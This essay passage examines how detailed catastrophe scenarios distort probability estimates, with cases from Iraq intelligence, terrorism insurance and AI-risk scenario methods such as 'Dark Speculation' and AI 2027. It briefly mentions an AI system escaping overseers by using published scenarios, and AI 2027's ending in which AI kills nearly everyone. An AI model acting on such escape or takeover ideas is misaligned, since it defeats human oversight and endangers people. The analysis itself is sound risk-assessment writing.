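A scenario needs detail, because officials can't rehearse for "some kind of disaster". But each added detail makes a scenario less likely and can make it seem more likely, as Tversky and Kahneman showed in their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They asked some students to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, and others the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The typical estimates were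 2.2 per cent for any such flood and 3.1 per cent for one caused by a Californian earthquake, although the first category includes the second.

The same paper is the source of Yudkowsky's example about a break in US-Soviet relations, where the error was larger. The analysts whose question included an invasion of Poland gave a probability of 0.47 per cent, more than three times the 0.14 per cent that the others gave. Their training did not prevent the error, perhaps because each analyst saw only one version of the question and could not compare the two.

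The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that considering several scenarios together can also distort experts' probability estimates. In experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists on Canada and Japan to work through detailed possible futures for those countries. As they imagined more ways things could change, they raised the probability of change without lowering the other probabilities enough. Their estimates added up to more than one, when they should have totaled exactly one because only one of the futures would happen. The effect was strongest among experts who drew on many different ideas, who were usually the better forecasters.

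Rescaling the numbers does not fully correct the error. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert gives a government a 70 per cent chance of surviving and a 30 per cent chance of falling. The expert then studies three ways in which it might fall, and gives them chances of 25, 20 and 15 per cent. The total is now:

70 + 25 + 20 + 15 = 130

Dividing each figure by 1.3 brings the total back to 100, but the estimated chance that the government will fall has risen from 30 to 46 per cent, even though the expert has learned nothing new about the government. A higher figure could be justified if the expert had overlooked some of these dangers, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show whether the expert has corrected an oversight or been carried away by a story.

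The security expert Bruce Schneier raised a more practical objection in 2005, when he began to criticise spending on "movie-plot threats", attacks imagined so vividly that they seem to need their own defence. A defence against one plot is useful only if the attackers choose that plot, and they can easily choose another. Schneier preferred to spend the money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the attackers do. Dahl found that informants and tips stopped most of the domestic plots he studied, which supports Schneier's view.

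Suicide hijacking was a movie-plot threat before 2001, and Richard Clarke credited Tom Clancy's novels with making him aware of it. A rule against considering such threats would have excluded it. Schneier's objection to movie-plot threats works better as a test of defences than of scenarios. Stronger cockpit doors would have passed that test because they help against hijackers of every kind, but a permanent guard on one building would have failed.

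### Iraq

The case for war with Iraq shows how much damage an imagined threat can do. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice said on television that there would always be some uncertainty about how soon Iraq could acquire nuclear weapons, "but we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". The engineers argued for delaying Challenger in the same way, on the grounds that the government should act before it has proof if the possible harm is terrible enough.

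The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. About 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the war and the violence that followed.

Postponing a shuttle launch would have caused NASA some delay and embarrassment, while an invasion was certain to kill people. The warning of a mushroom cloud drew attention to the harm of doing nothing, but people who reason from the worst case also have to count the harm the precaution would do.

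The error about Iraq's weapons was also a failure of imagination, though of another kind. Few analysts seriously considered that Saddam Hussein might have got rid of the weapons and still behaved as though he had something to hide. They argued about individual pieces of evidence, such as whether some aluminium tubes were for a nuclear programme, but they had no red teams to attack the main conclusion and wrote no papers comparing explanations for Saddam's behaviour. Asking analysts to suppose that an invasion had found no weapons, and to explain why, would have taken little effort.

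The Pentagon did set up a small group to challenge the intelligence agencies, but the group pushed for more alarming conclusions. Administration officials thought the agencies' assessments of Iraq were too cautious. The group was assigned to study links between terrorists and their supporters, and it was modeled on Team B, a panel of outsiders who argued in 1976 that the CIA was underestimating Soviet military strength. A red team will probably reach a more alarming conclusion if the people who choose its members already want one.

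Imagination was only one of the war's causes. The agencies also had faulty evidence, Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and some American leaders had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam.

### Separating the writers from the pricers

One way to limit exaggeration is to stop the people who imagine a catastrophe from also deciding how likely it is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing this for advanced AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on the record count only the first group and so fall into the Lucretius problem. Carpenter and colleagues want to move events steadily from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and to put a price on each:

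1. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurance company, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. It sends the story to a separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance. They estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined events.
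5. It publishes the story and the new total, then writes another story.

Imagining terrorist threats is already partly routine. The US Treasury runs a programme that shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, and it sends them imaginary attacks to assess. One is a kind of attack that has never happened in any city. A car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and the wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

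The Treasury mainly asked insurers how large the losses would be. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask how likely the attack is, which is the question most open to exaggeration. The Treasury's exercise therefore shows that insurers can estimate the losses from an unprecedented event, but not that they can judge its probability.

The basic calculation multiplies the yearly chance of each type of event by its average loss and adds up the results. Suppose there are ten types of catastrophe, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance and a loss of 100. People have observed one type, imagined five others and not thought of the remaining four.

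| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| All ten types (the true figure) | 10 × 0.01 × 100 | 10 |
| The observed type only | 1 × 0.01 × 100 | 1 |
| The observed type and five imagined ones | 6 × 0.01 × 100 | 6 |
| The same six, with the chance of the imagined ones doubled | (1 × 0.01 × 100) + (5 × 0.02 × 100) | 11 |

Speculation brings the estimate much closer to the truth. Doubling the probabilities of the imagined events brings it closer still, but only because the exaggeration happens to make up for the four types that nobody has imagined. An insurer that used the figure of 11 would set aside roughly the right amount of money, but a government that used the separate figures to choose its defences would think five of the dangers were twice as likely as they are and would ignore another four.

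The example also shows how much exaggeration the method can tolerate. The analyst who counts only the observed type is wrong by 9. If underwriters multiply the chances of the five imagined types by *f*, their estimate is 1 + 5*f*, which is wrong by more than 9 when:

1 + 5*f* > 19, or *f* > 3.6

In this example, speculating about imagined events is better than ignoring them unless people overestimate their probability by a factor of more than 3.6. Such overestimates are easy to make with very rare events. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to an event whose true chance is 1 in 10,000 has overestimated it a hundredfold.

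### What the model assumes

Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors about the cost of an imagined event average out to zero. Such errors make the total less precise but do not make it systematically too high or too low. The experiments on detailed stories give a reason to doubt that errors about probability would also cancel out, because the stories consistently raised the estimates of Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters and Tetlock's experts.

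The paper also recommends "thick" narratives, rich in detail about causes. These are useful for finding defences, but people find them too convincing. An agency could easily check for this by asking half the underwriters to estimate the probability of the full story and the other half to estimate the probability of its outcome alone, such as a radioactive bomb in any American city. If the full story received the higher probability, the detail probably inflated the estimate.

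The paper's main result compares an analyst who doesn't speculate with one who does, and uses the second analyst's estimate as the standard. If the first analyst has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each imagined event, the missing 80 per cent of the expected loss from those events is counted as an error. That follows if the underwriters' prices are right, but the model can't show that they are.

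Carpenter and colleagues consider what happens when people panic. They describe a "red line" event, one with such a high expected loss that a regulator would ban or delay AI. If the writers are anxious but the underwriters are calm, keeping them apart helps, because the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. If both are anxious, somebody who never read the story may make the better decision. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when one story has a large effect on the average. In the case where separation helps, Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters become more sceptical as the imagined disaster gets bigger. Experiments would need to test whether real underwriters do this.

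The model's other assumptions are less important or easier to relax. It assumes that catastrophes occur at random, although one successful attack often leads to others and a power failure can bring down banks and transport. It also assumes that nobody forgets a scenario once it is written down, but British officials forgot much of Exercise Alice.

Publishing the scenarios is a harder problem, because terrorists might learn from them and an AI system that wanted to escape control might use them to choose a method its overseers had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice exaggerated estimates or ignored warnings.

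The method may be most useful for listing places to intervene, which does not require accurate probabilities. In another of the paper's stories, a terrorist asks an AI model for a nerve agent that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory and spreads the poison through 20 New York subway cars during the morning rush hour. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. Analysts can draw several warning signs from the story, such as the request to the model and orders for certain chemicals, and then move to the later steps of the warning method that the 9/11 Commission described. Monitoring those signs could be worthwhile even if underwriters' estimates of the attack's probability differed by a factor of ten.

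Nobody has yet tried the full process on AI. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it.

### Stories and war games about AI

*AI 2027* is the best-known AI scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. It describes, almost month by month, how a fictional company automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control.

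A story like this is almost certain to be wrong in some details. If it depended on 20 independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all of them would happen is only:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

The authors knew this and said from the start that events could easily take longer. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story and gave a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. That was before the rapid advances of 2026, so the estimate may change again. Critics can fairly say that the title encouraged readers to take one possible year as a prediction. But the scenario is specific enough to check, and its authors have changed their estimates in public, which makes their mistakes easier to see than those of most other people who write about catastrophes.

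War games let the participants change the story. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies competing to build advanced systems. Its organisers reported in 2025 on 43 games over four years, in which races between the players often made the situation more dangerous. Such games are useful for finding ways a crisis might develop, but they provide little evidence of how often real governments would race, because the designers wrote the rules and the players knew that nobody would get hurt.

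Exercises can also make a threat look smaller. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND Corporation study in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Language models made little difference to the quality of their plans. That was reassuring about the models of the time, but by 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons.

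In 2024 the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two exercises with AI companies on attacks involving AI systems. In January 2025 it drew on both to publish a voluntary guide to how companies and officials should share information about such incidents. The guide deals more with cybersecurity than with loss of control, but it is a clear case of an AI exercise producing something people could use afterwards.

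In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed making such work a duty of the Defense Department. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would require the department to hold secret and public exercises on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human experts in many fields. The department would then write plans for responding to the crises in those exercises and look for gaps in its own powers. Officials would have to report to Congress each year and explain any targets they had missed.

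Harrigan's proposal follows the Commission's four steps more closely than the House Intelligence Committee's review does. It would use definitions of dangerous abilities, including deception and acting without human direction, to decide what intelligence to collect. The reports to Congress would also make it less likely that an exercise would be forgotten, as one was in Britain. But much of the text is about competition with China, and it has no provision for estimating how likely the scenarios are or checking those estimates later. Harrigan submitted it to the House Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments members may vote on, so the submission did not by itself require anyone to hold an exercise.

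No good public evidence shows that an AI scenario or war game has changed a major decision by a government or a company. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, so a scenario can reach the top of a government, unlike the theory about airliners in 2001. But his remark doesn't show that the scenario changed anything he did. Even if a policy changed soon after an exercise, officials might have held the exercise because they already wanted the change.
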